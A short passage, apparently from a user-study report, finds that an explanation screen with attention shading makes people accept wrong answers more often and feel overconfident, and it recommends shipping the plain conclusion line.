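The full screen passes the first check, so a team that ran only that check would release it, but it fails two others. People accepted wrong answers 7 percentage points more often with the screen than without an explanation (interval about 1 to 13), and their confidence was 11 points higher than the share of correct answers. Random highlights raised acceptance by a similar amount and the plain ablation result did not, so the shading is the likely cause.

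In this case, the team should release the plain conclusion line and drop the merged attention view. If it prefers to redesign the shading, it needs to rerun the test with new participants, because the first ones already know which answers were wrong.
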